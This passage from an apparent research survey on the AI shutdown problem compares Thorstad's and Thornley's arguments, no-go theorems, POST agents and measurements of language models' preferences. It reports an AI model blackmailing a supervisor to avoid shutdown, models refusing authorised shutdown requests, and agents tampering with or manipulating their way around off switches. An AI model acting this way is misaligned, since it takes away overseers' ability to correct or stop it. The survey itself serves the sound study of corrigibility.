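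Thorstad mentions an experiment that considerably weakens his case. Claude 4, an AI model made by Anthropic, learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The model was trying to prevent a shutdown that was still being planned, so the distinction between preferences before and after a shutdown request offers little reassurance here.

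### From some resistance to catastrophic resistance

Thorstad lays out the argument from observed failures as a series of claims:

1. Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably do so too.
3. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably resist when their actions would lead to existential catastrophe.
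4. It is therefore difficult to design a competent agent that accepts shutdown in those circumstances.

Thorstad thinks few critics will dispute the first two claims. To get from the first to the second, we need only assume that future systems will be somewhat like present ones and that nobody will have fixed the problem.

The step to the third claim requires much more, namely evidence that resistance persists when the stakes are very high and the request is clear. Thorstad considers the existing language-model experiments too few and too low in stakes to provide it. The last step requires a reason to think that interventions would fail or cost too much, because a problem that is likely to occur if nobody acts may still be easy to fix.

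*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, measures how models respond to clear requests. It inserted shutdown requests into records of software work and gave seven models a way to check that each request came from an authorised operator. The 63,000 tests used six kinds of request on three sets of tasks. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on the third. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the third set. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% on any set.

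These figures support Thorstad's view that present models usually stop when asked. But on the set drawn from real developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine, so doubt about who was asking doesn't explain them all. Some models' replies expressed a wish to finish their work first.

The results also suggest that an urgent reason doesn't always make a request more persuasive. The models complied most often when told that their task had been cancelled. On the set with the most failures, they refused 6.1% of requests that cited a production emergency, one of the highest rates for any kind of request. Models that refused usually questioned whether these requests were authentic, so they might also mistake an alarming message for a trick in a real emergency.

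The tasks were ordinary programming, so these results don't measure what a model would do if continuing would be catastrophic. Biyani and colleagues also note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to shut down would get a perfect score. They tested only goals given in the prompt, and a model might resist more strongly when pursuing a harmful goal it had acquired in training.

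That last possibility matters because the agents in catastrophic situations may not be typical. Thorstad argues that shutdown avoidance is most naturally read as a claim about agents already pursuing goals that would disempower humanity. On this reading, the claim explains why people couldn't stop such agents, but doesn't show that anyone will build them. This is a sound objection to using shutdown results as evidence that AI will turn against people.

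Agents that care about human wishes offer only limited reassurance, because the agents heading for a catastrophe may not be typical. Some might be heading for one by mistake, and a request could correct them. Others would be doing so because they don't care what people want. Suppose that only 5% of capable agents are indifferent to people, but that these are 20 times as likely as the rest to be on course for a catastrophe. About half of the agents on such a course would then be indifferent, and a request would give them no reason to stop. Agents could therefore refuse rarely in ordinary work but often when a catastrophe is at stake. Nobody has measured these proportions, so the example is a reason to doubt extrapolation in either direction.

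### Thornley on a trained aversion

Training an agent to dislike tampering is an obvious plan if that dislike lets it escape the First Theorem. Such an agent would violate the theorem's third condition. Thornley had already called this condition a natural one to violate, but gave two reasons why violating it can be at most part of a solution.

First, the agent's aversion to manipulation may be too narrow. Suppose developers train an agent by giving it a lower reward whenever it blocks someone's access to the shutdown button. After enough training, it reliably lets the person through. A capable agent could still make threats or promises, mislead people about what it is doing, get another agent to block the button, or build a decoy. Developers could train against each method they thought of, but they couldn't tell whether the agent had learned to avoid manipulation in general or only the methods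 they had trained against.

Thornley thinks the second outcome is a real possibility because there seems to be no simple rule for what counts as manipulating the button. A commenter on the forum post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* gives the example of an AI whose job is to make money for its owner, and which persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. It is hard to say whether the AI is just doing its job or bribing its owner to keep it running.

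The second reason is that the aversion may be too weak. It might outweigh anything the agent could gain in training, but after deployment the agent might find an opportunity to achieve far more than before. The sorting machine faces this problem when the afternoon's yield goes from 40 letters to 1,000. Thornley uses the Third Theorem to support both worries, since a patient agent may be willing to make large sacrifices to find a new method of tampering, and acting against an aversion may be one of them.

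Thorstad replies that developers would have to train in this particular aversion only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. An agent with a general concern for people wouldn't need to be trained separately not to interfere with its shutdown button. Thornley does argue that it is hard to create agents that always do what we want. But Thorstad's dog often disobeys and still wouldn't eat its owner, and an agent can likewise fall well short of always doing what we want without being willing to destroy humanity.

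This is a fair point about what Thornley has shown. But the general concern must also come from training, and it could be too narrow or too weak. "Respecting what people want" is no easier to define than "manipulating a button", although a model will have seen far more examples of it. Thorstad offers some evidence that models learn it well. Asked to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused on moral grounds to give everyone tumours for research. The refusal shows that the model knew what people would object to, but it is much weaker evidence about how a more capable agent would act if it had a great deal to gain.

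### What remains in dispute

A defender of the theorems can accept much of what Thorstad says about requests. An agent that dislikes defying people violates the third condition of the First Theorem, so the theorem allows for the kind of agent Thorstad describes. The two sides disagree about how likely trained agents are to have this dislike.

Thornley adds that we can be no more confident that an agent won't tamper than we are that it violates at least one condition. If we were 80% sure that a useful agent cared enough about requests to violate the third condition, and sure that it met all the others, we could be at most 80% sure that it would never tamper. This sets an upper limit but provides no evidence about whether the right figure is 80% or 99.9%. Thorstad expects agents with a reasonable grasp of morality to heed an emphatic warning, while Thornley thinks that nobody understands AI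 systems well enough to be confident of that.

Thorstad and Thornley also set different standards of proof. Thorstad holds that the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe is a strong one and needs a correspondingly strong argument, especially when governments and donors act on it. Thornley asks what would give us real assurance that an agent will shut down. Both standards are reasonable, and the present evidence meets neither. If an agent had a 1% chance of resisting shutdown in an emergency, it would be wrong to claim that it probably would resist, but the risk would still be far too high for a developer relying on the off switch to prevent a catastrophe.

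The burden of proof therefore depends on the claim. Someone who cites the theorems or the observed failures to show that catastrophic resistance is likely has to supply the missing assumptions about what future agents will care about. A developer who says a powerful system is safe because people can turn it off has to show that the system will accept shutdown, and pointing out gaps in Thornley's argument doesn't show that.

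## What becomes of each result when its assumptions are weakened

Many replies to these results change an assumption. Thorstad assumes that agents mind defying a request, a possibility the First Theorem excludes. Gleave points out that Carey's robot fails only because its programmers made a mistake. For purely logical reasons, changing an assumption affects a theorem differently from a single case.

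### Larger and smaller classes

Weakening a condition of an impossibility theorem about a class of agents produces a larger class, which contains every agent in the old one and usually some others. The theorem doesn't cover the added agents, so it needs a new proof for the larger class. That may be impossible, because a single added agent that is both useful and shutdown-neutral makes the wider claim false. An observed failure needs no new proof, because an agent in the old class that resists shutdown is also in the larger class and refutes any guarantee that covers the larger class.

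If the conditions are instead made stricter, the theorem still holds, because it already covered every agent that meets them. But the agent that failed may not meet the new conditions.

The office theorem, for example, covers machines that score k points per letter and count nothing else, where k is zero or more. If we widen the class to include machines that compare letters only between shifts of equal length, it includes Splitter and the theorem becomes false, even though Counter is still in the class and still jams its button. If we narrow the class to machines with k = 0, it no longer includes Counter. The theorem stays true, but only because none of the remaining machines is useful.

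| | No-go theorem | One failure | One success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class grows | Needs a new proof, and one useful, neutral newcomer refutes it | Stays in the class | Stays in the class |
| Class shrinks | Stays true, perhaps of very few useful agents | May drop out | May drop out |

An observed failure still counts when the class of designs grows, because it shows that at least one design in the class fails. One failure among ten designs means that at least a tenth of them fail, but if the class grows to a thousand, the same failure shows only that at least a thousandth do. People who doubt a theorem therefore tend to look for a wider class, where it may not hold, and people who doubt a failure tend to look for a narrower one that excludes it. Gleave's reply to Carey, for example, narrows the class to correctly implemented robots.

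### Changing the case instead of the class

A failure can also disappear because someone has changed the agent's circumstances. In Carey's paired games, a faulty robot avoids its shutdown button when a detour gains it 0.01, but not when the detour loses it 0.01. If we weaken the assumption that the detour gains 0.01, and assume only that it gains or loses at most 0.01, the class includes both games and so still contains the failure. Replacing the gain with a loss switches to a different game, in which the robot behaves well, but doesn't weaken the assumption.

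The two moves support different conclusions, though both can be described as relaxing an assumption. In Neth's example, when 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, a confident Rob books the hotel without asking her, but when only 1% are, he asks. Someone who objects that Alice is more reliable than Neth supposes has changed the case. The objection doesn't restore a guarantee that was supposed to hold however reliable Alice was, but it matters for estimating how often robots like Rob would bypass people.

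### How physicists got round a no-go theorem

Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, argues that physicists have often misread what such theorems imply. On this analysis, a no-go theorem is a contradiction among several elements:

- a goal, G, such as a theory of a certain kind;
- physical assumptions, P;
- the mathematical structure, M, that represents those assumptions;
- the framework, F, which may be a physical theory, a model or pure mathematics;
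- sometimes further background assumptions, B, such as the confirmed predictions of quantum mechanics.

They can't all stand, so physicists have to give up at least one:

¬G ∨ ¬P ∨ ¬M ∨ ¬F ∨ ¬B.

The theorem doesn't determine which element to give up. Physicists have often given up the goal because it is the only element that nobody has yet achieved. As a result, they have abandoned whole research programmes.

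Dardashti's main example concerns symmetries, which are changes that leave the laws of physics the same. External symmetries involve space and time, such as moving an experiment a metre to the left. Internal symmetries involve other changes, such as exchanging protons and neutrons, which the strong nuclear force affects in the same way. In the 1960s, physicists hoped to combine the two kinds in a single structure where they were not independent of each other, partly to explain why protons and neutrons have slightly different masses.

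In 1964 McGlinn proved that one way of combining spacetime and internal symmetries was impossible. Extending the result to a wider range of structures took a new proof each time. O'Raifeartaigh's proof in 1965 covered only structures with a finite number of parameters. Coleman and Mandula's proof in 1967 removed that limit but needed new assumptions about how particles scatter.

The Coleman–Mandula theorem has five explicit conditions, and it ended most work on combining the two kinds of symmetry. Yet between 1971 and 1974, three groups with other aims built theories that did combine them, now called supersymmetric theories. The theorem was still correct, but it also relied on an unlisted assumption, that a structure called a Lie algebra represents the symmetries. The new theories used a more general structure, a graded Lie algebra, which mathematicians had introduced in the 1950s.

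John von Neumann's 1932 proof about quantum mechanics had a similar history. It was supposed to rule out hidden variables, which are unobserved facts that would complete the theory. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that one of its assumptions was equivalent to the conclusion. Some physicists still called the proof decisive in 1963. In 1966, John Bell argued that it didn't justify von Neumann's informal conclusion. Theories with hidden variables exist, although later theorems restrict them.

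Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are at first best understood as "go theorems", because they show which approaches researchers could try. Dardashti's examples don't show how often such approaches succeed, since they were chosen partly because researchers had found a way around the theorem. But the advice suits engineers even better than physicists, because an engineer can try to build a system that violates an assumption, while a physicist has to hope that nature violates it.

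For shutdown, the goal is an agent that is both useful and neutral, and researchers have tried several of Dardashti's routes. Goldstein and Robinson give up part of the goal by accepting agents that seek shutdown. An agent that dislikes defying people violates an assumption about what agents care about. The off-switch game uses a different framework, in which a human's choices carry information. Thornley drops Completeness. This resembles the change that led to supersymmetry because it replaces a single ranking of all lotteries with a more general structure.

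### Agents with preferences only at equal lengths

Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Its preferential gaps are wider than those people usually have. If you can't decide between becoming an accountant and becoming a clown, an extra million dollars a year for being a clown would probably make you choose that. No improvement to a trajectory, however large, makes a POST-agent prefer it to one of a different length.

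Thornley considers the objection that a POST-agent would sometimes resist shutdown, since an agent that lacks a preference sometimes chooses each option. He replies that a competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run, because every possible length has a nonzero probability whatever the agent does. Deciding whether to resist shutdown therefore means choosing between lotteries that differ in how likely each length is and in how much the agent achieves at each length.

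The argument then also requires that an agent with no preference among several outcomes prefers not to give something up to make some of them more likely. For example, if you don't mind which flavour of ice cream a spinning wheel picks for you, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. A POST-agent has no preference among lengths, so it won't give something up to shift probability between them.

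Thornley illustrates this with an agent that wants only paperclips and can allow or resist shutdown:

| | Chance of a short run | Paperclips in a short run | Paperclips in a long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A POST-agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown at each trajectory length. Resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip at every length, so it allows shutdown, even though its goal is useless to people. The proposal's main attraction is that designers could get the agent's other preferences badly wrong and still be able to turn it off.

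The argument doesn't apply if resisting improves the agent's prospects for at least one run length. Suppose the agent would treat surviving after resisting as evidence that it was powerful, and would therefore expect 10 paperclips in that case instead of 2. Resisting is then worse if the run is short and better if it is long, so the comparison no longer settles the choice. Thornley expects such cases to cause little trouble, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. An agent that reasoned this way would therefore prefer feeble attempts, which would rarely succeed. This is a prediction about what future agents will treat as evidence, and Thornley doesn't prove it.

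Another worry is that incomplete preferences won't last. Someone could offer an agent with incomplete preferences a series of trades that left it paying for something it could have had for free, and the agent might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but a designer only needs to be able to train an agent to do it.

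### A reward for varying the length

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to satisfy POST in small gridworlds. One game ends after two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds a third. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the short game and a coin worth 4 in the long one. It should press the button half the time and collect the better available coin in either case.

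The agent plays each gridworld 32 times in a row. On the i-th run, its reward for a coin worth c is

λ<sup>a − (i − 1)/k</sup> × c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at the length it chose. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, and was 0.9 in these gridworlds. Dividing by m removes the advantage long runs have because they contain more coins. The factor with λ penalises repeating the same length. After ten long runs and no short ones, this factor is 0.59 for another long run and 1.69 for a short one.

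The agent can't observe or remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues proved that the agent maximises its expected reward only if it chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible at each.

Cullen and colleagues used two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared this reward with an ordinary one that paid the value of each coin. They then tested the agents in 200 gridworlds with designs that the agents had not met in training:

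| Algorithm | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO | Penalises repetition | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C | Penalises repetition | 0.742 | 0.769 |

With two possible lengths, an agent that chose one of them 79% of the time would score about 0.75 for Neutrality. The agents are therefore much more neutral than those with ordinary training, but they score well below the near-optimal level that Thorstad attributes to them. Their higher Usefulness surprised the researchers, who suspect that choosing randomly kept the agents from overfitting to the training gridworlds. On those gridworlds, the agents trained with the ordinary reward were more useful.

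The project's work on language models shows how changing the circumstances of a test can weaken a positive result. An earlier online version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes giving two models the chance to pay for a later shutdown. Before training, the models were more likely to pay than not on more than half of the prompts, and training reduced that to at most 1%. The researchers later found that some of these results were partly due to the order in which they had listed the options. They repeated the work with four other models, randomised the order, and let the models reason before answering.

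The corrected version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, from October 2026, includes a task in which a model summarises a legal case. The model has a 65% chance of being shut down early, with a summary worth 3 points, and a 35% chance of being shut down later, with a summary worth 9. It can spend time on a script that cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 25%, but the summary then loses 2 points in either case. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a model that wouldn't give up points to influence shutdown wouldn't spend time on it. On tests like this, the trained models still gave up points to influence shutdown in 66% to 93% of their answers, which was 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models with ordinary training. Because the researchers changed the models as well as the test, comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the order of the options.

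### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that Usefulness, as Cullen and colleagues measure it, ignores what an agent could gain by running for longer, so it differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. In the gridworld with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent with perfect scores collects 3 on average, while one that always presses the button collects 4. If the larger coin were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100. Thorstad points out that this loss can grow without limit. As a share of what the button-pressing agent collects, it can't exceed half when there are two possible run lengths, but with ten it could reach nine tenths.

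Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who argues against paying taxes on the grounds that, whether or not they go to jail, they would be better off with the money. This argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had anticipated the comparison. He says the tax argument is bad because you would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail, whereas a POST-agent has no such preference between a long life with fewer paperclips and a short one with more. So the agent isn't being inconsistent, but it still loses the coins.

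Thornley's better reply concerns agents outside the gridworlds. POST and some further conditions together imply that an agent maximises expected utility as if it couldn't affect how long it will run. Such an agent doesn't choose at random when to stop, and it can still invest. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. If it gives equal weight to a short run and a long one, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests.

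Equal weights can still lead to poor choices. If the investment returned $1.50, the agent would take the dollar instead, even with a 99% chance of running long enough to collect. Designers can avoid this by training the agent to give long runs more weight. The agent would still lose out by refusing to give up anything just to run longer. Designers want that refusal when people are trying to shut the agent down, but it is a drawback if a flat battery also counts as shutdown, because the agent then won't give up anything just to stay charged.

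Thorstad's objection therefore applies fully to the gridworlds but less strongly to the agents that Thornley hopes to build. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness and plan to test performance without fixing the length of the run. Whether the POST-agent works as a counterexample also depends on which no-go claim it is meant to refute. Thornley's argument against neutral agents required only that useful agents have many preferences between trajectories of the same length, and POST-agents do. If "useful" instead means collecting as many coins as possible, the conflict is clear without an experiment, because such an agent will delay its shutdown whenever doing so brings in more coins.

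### Hudson's alternative

Hudson also thinks that POST can reduce performance, and that it falls short of corrigibility because the agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose people have ordered an agent to stop, and there is a 0.1% chance that it will keep running anyway. It can hand over its work, which is worth 1 however long it runs, or prepare for a long run, which is worth 5 if it survives and nothing otherwise. If the agent gives short and long runs equal weight, those weights stay the same when the command arrives, even though a long run is now very unlikely. Handing over scores 2 (1 + 1) and preparing scores 5 (0 + 5), so the agent prepares. Putting more weight on long runs, which helped with the investment, makes this problem worse.

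An agent that spends its last hour preparing for a future it almost certainly won't have isn't resisting shutdown, and Thornley claims only that POST-agents allow shutdown. But such an agent isn't very useful or cooperative.

Hudson's corrigibility transformation, which scores each action as if the agent refused updates and adds a small bonus δ for accepting them, keeps complete preferences. In Hudson's gridworld, a detour lets the agent disable the tile that may send a shutdown signal. With made-up values and δ = 0.1, the scores are:

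| Action | Old goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Detour, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |

Under the old goal, the agent takes the direct route and refuses to shut down. If its designers removed the option to refuse, it would make the detour. Under the new goal, it takes the direct route and accepts shutdown.

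The new goal is also myopic. The agent maximises only the reward for its next action, so it has no reason to protect the goal for the sake of later rewards. Thornley expected an agent without patience to look as if it were flailing. This one doesn't, because the reward for each action includes a forecast of that action's long-term results under the old goal, which lets the agent plan ahead without valuing its own later rewards. This construction suggests a way to do without Thornley's seemingly safe premise that useful agents must be patient, at least if patience means caring about one's own future rewards.

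### What Nayebi's ranked agent gives up

Nayebi's remedy for Proposition 1 is an agent with five scores, ranked in this order: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact on the world and doing the task. In the one-step game this agent still maximises a single number, the weighted sum of its scores, so the remedy must work by some means other than giving up a single objective.

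In the earlier example, the REWIRE action from Proposition 1 brought later rewards worth 189. Suppose the designer keeps a single reward function but includes in it a penalty of 190 for tampering, applied when the tampering happens. The agent then loses by tampering even if it would otherwise earn nothing.

The penalty works only because the designer knows how large the reward can be. If REWIRE gave a reward of 100 per step instead of 21, the later rewards would be worth 900 and the agent would tamper. Proposition 1 covers environments with ever larger rewards, so for any fixed penalty there is one in which the agent gains more by tampering than the penalty takes away. Nayebi's positive result avoids this by capping the value of the task in advance.

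The ranked agent's design thus drops three assumptions: that the environment can always offer more than the designer's largest penalty, that a catastrophe brings a positive reward, and that carrying on is worth more than stopping even after people have asked the agent to stop. The design still combines the agent's scores into a single number, a weighted sum. If that sum was all the agent maximised, and an environment let the agent replace the whole sum with a large enough constant, the argument of Proposition 1 would apply to it too. Separate scores may make mistakes easier to find, but they wouldn't prevent the argument from applying.

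### Conditions that hold only approximately

Real agents won't satisfy a theorem's conditions exactly, so it matters whether its conclusion survives small departures from them. Thornley's Second Theorem holds up well. With complete preferences, the fact-finder lacks a preference in at most 6 of its 36 pairs of runs. If we allow it a few preferential gaps, it can still be indifferent in at most 6 pairs, because that limit depends only on Transitivity. With 3 gaps, it therefore has a preference in at least 27 pairs. To have no preference in any pair, it would need at least 30 gaps. An agent that violates Completeness only slightly gains very little neutrality, which is why POST has to violate it so thoroughly.

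The positive results depend more on margins. If an agent misjudges the value of each option by at most η, and the safe option leads by more than 2η, its errors can't change its choice. Utility indifference has no margin, because it makes the agent value continuing and shutting down equally. In the example of Hudson's method, accepting shutdown is worth δ more than refusing, and a designer can make δ large. The direct route is worth more than the detour by the amount the agent would lose by taking the detour, which the designer may not control. If the agent lost nothing by disabling the tile, there would be no margin.

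Nayebi's theorem for agents that act over many steps allows for errors of this kind. It gives an upper limit on the probability of a safety violation when the agent has learned each of the five scores with a small mean squared error and plans slightly less than optimally. A small average error doesn't rule out large errors in rare situations. If the mean squared error is 0.0001, errors above 0.1 can still occur in up to 1% of cases. The 1% limit holds only for situations like those used to measure the error. An agent that makes thousands of decisions also has many chances to encounter a situation where the error is large.

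*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* examines whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will also do so in a similar one. It models shutdown as a state that the agent can't leave, and counts an agent as safe if it enters that state even when it could avoid it. The paper proves that this kind of safety is stable in two settings. If the agent's policy is close to optimal, a small enough change in the environment doesn't make it take longer to shut down. For a class of models that includes language models, the paper proves a limit on how fast the probability of not shutting down can grow as the environment changes.

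The paper also describes cases in which an arbitrarily small change produces an agent that never shuts down. If shutting down is worth 10 to an agent and its best alternative is worth 9, the agent still shuts down when every value changes by at most 0.1. But if both are worth 10 and the agent shuts down only because of how it breaks ties, the slightest improvement in the alternative could keep it running forever. A proof of stability is therefore useful only if you know how large the margin is and how much the new environment differs from the old one.

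No such margin is known for POST. By Thornley's definition, an agent that always chooses the long run has a preference, but one that chooses it 99% of the time does not, so a tiny difference in behaviour decides whether the argument applies. The language models in the corrected experiments came fairly close to POST when they chose between outcomes that were certain. They scored at least 0.99 for Usefulness, and their estimated Neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88, where a perfectly even chooser would score about 0.90. Yet they usually accepted a loss to influence shutdown when the outcomes were uncertain. They may not have been close enough to POST, or they may have violated one of the other conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet.

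## Whether trained systems meet the theorems' assumptions

A theorem about a class of agents applies to an AI model only if the model belongs to that class, and whether it does is an empirical question. The office machines were easy to classify because their designs specify how they choose. A language model's design doesn't specify its preferences, so researchers have to infer them from its behaviour.

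### How confident we can be that an agent won't tamper

By Thornley's argument, we can be no more confident that an agent won't tamper with the button than we are that it violates at least one of the conditions. To predict tampering from the First Theorem, we have to assume that the agent meets the theorem's six conditions and prefers one outcome of the button to the other. If we are 95% sure of each of these seven claims, the chance that at least one is false is at most 7 × 5% = 35%. We can therefore be at most 35% confident that the agent will leave the button alone when its choice affects only the probability of a press. This limit holds however the claims are related, and it falls to 1 − 0.95<sup>7</sup>, or about 30%, if they are independent.

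The limit rises quickly as our confidence in the claims falls:

| Confidence in each claim | Ceiling with no assumption about dependence | Ceiling if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7% | 7% |
| 95% | 35% | 30% |
| 90% | 70% | 52% |
| 80% | None | 79% |

If someone is 80% confident in each of the seven claims, the chances of error add up to 140%. Without an assumption about how the claims depend on one another, that total puts no limit on the chance that at least one is wrong. The argument is therefore strong only for someone who is very sure of all seven.

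The probability that the agent behaves well may be lower than the ceiling, because an agent can violate a condition and still tamper with the button. Thornley doubts, for example, that violating Transitivity would do much to keep an agent from tampering. If the ceiling were 30% and half of that probability came from violations that made no difference, we should be only 15% confident that the agent would leave the button alone.

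The theorem assumes transitivity over all lotteries, so a single cycle in an agent's preferences violates it. Every real system probably has at least one cycle, which would raise the ceiling to nearly 100%. But the proof uses the conditions only for the lotteries the agent faces at the button, which are what it expects if the button is pressed, what it expects if it isn't, and mixtures of the two. An agent with cyclic preferences among jokes may still rank these lotteries consistently. The probabilities in the calculation should therefore be about this small set of lotteries, which most measurements of model preferences don't cover.

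### Do language models rank outcomes consistently?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and looked for the utilities that best predicted the answers.

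Larger models were more consistent. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all trios of outcomes would form a cycle, in which it prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average value of the possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. Still, 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million trios, so a rate of 0.5% would leave about 100,000 cycles.

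In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices, and that the real test is whether it extends to new ones. They took statements from the same list and had an AI model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. They checked the ladders, kept 100, and compared every step with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times. A model that prefers each step to the one below should choose a higher step over any fixed statement at least as often as it chooses a lower step over that statement.

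Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these seven-step comparisons never went down. The rate ranged from 10.1% for a model with only pre-training to 80.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere counts as a failure. If the six steps up a ladder failed independently, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that only about 8% of steps went the wrong way. A dip also needn't violate Transitivity in Thornley's sense. Suppose a model always picks step 5 over step 4, but picks step 4 over a third statement 50% of the time and step 5 over that statement 48% of the time. If having a preference means always choosing the same option, the model has no preference between the third statement and either step. It therefore violates Completeness,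 like the person who can't choose between accountant and clown even after the clown's pay goes up by a dollar.

The pass rate also varied by subject, averaging 38% for statements about personal freedom and 68% for those about life and species with reasoning off. Ajayi and colleagues left out the self-preservation outcomes because the original list already contained graded versions of them. Their averages are therefore a poor guide to how consistently a model would rank outcomes involving its own shutdown.

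### One ranking, several or none

Averaging can make a model look more consistent than it is. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, with reasoning off, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations concerned seven principles, such as loyalty and fairness, at six levels of severity. Testing each level in both orders of presentation gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

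In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles fitted the model's answers, meaning that the model favoured the higher-ranked violation at least half the time in every pair. Random choices would pass this test in only about one set in 400, so the models' answers were not random. But only 8 sets passed when the required share was 90%, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over severity and order, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, but for three of those four, the ranking matched none of the model's individual sets.

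Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether such inconsistencies are noise around one ranking. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, two factual and two about jokes and moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers could rule out a single ranking with random noise in nearly all cases, even when they held the prompt and the item order fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The mixture fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers, for example, included some rankings with Denver as the third-largest American city and another with Denver as the 41st.

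Their test is stricter than Transitivity. A model fails it if it picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time but A over C only 80% of the time, even though its majority choices are transitive.

Having several rankings would not necessarily stop a model from tampering. Suppose a model acts on a ranking that favours staying on 70% of the time, and on one that favours shutdown 30% of the time. Over many trials, it would appear to lack a preference. But if it meets the theorem's conditions each time it chooses, it tampers every time, trying to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed in 70% of cases and to cause it to be pressed in the rest. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models choose as if they had several rankings, so we don't know whether anything like this happens inside a model.

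Numerical answers are inconsistent too. If a person would pay $30 for a mug and $20 for a plate, they should be willing to pay $10 to swap the plate for the mug. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' estimates of such amounts and concluded that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. However, the models were judging what a person wants, and a model could be bad at that while being consistent about its own choices.

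### Four meanings of completeness

Completeness is harder to test because most experiments force the model to choose. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a rough measure of it and found that larger models were more decisive. When models were undecided, they often gave the same letter whichever option it stood for. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". The researchers interpreted this as indifference because counting such answers as an even split made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

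But a model with a preferential gap could answer in the same way as an indifferent one. To tell them apart, one would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then always chose it, as an indifferent model would in the example of the envelopes of dollar bills. The better fit is some evidence of indifference, because a single utility number represents wide gaps badly, but the fit would hardly reveal narrow gaps.

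Other researchers define completeness differently. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a test that asks each question in both orders and counts indecision or a change of answer as a violation. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures the probability that the model answers with one of the options on offer. These definitions give four different verdicts on a model that always answers "A":

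| Source | What completeness requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Decisive choices, averaged over both orders | Indifferent |
| *Sparks of Rationality* | The same definite choice in both orders | Violates completeness |
| *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* | An answer from the menu | Perfectly complete |
| Thornley | No preferential gaps | Unclear until one option improves |

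The Second Theorem uses only the last definition in the table, so a high score on any of the three measures above it doesn't show that a model has no gaps.

### Stability across wordings and options

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little when they translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options or surrounded the questions with software logs. None of these changes gave the models a new reason to prefer one option.

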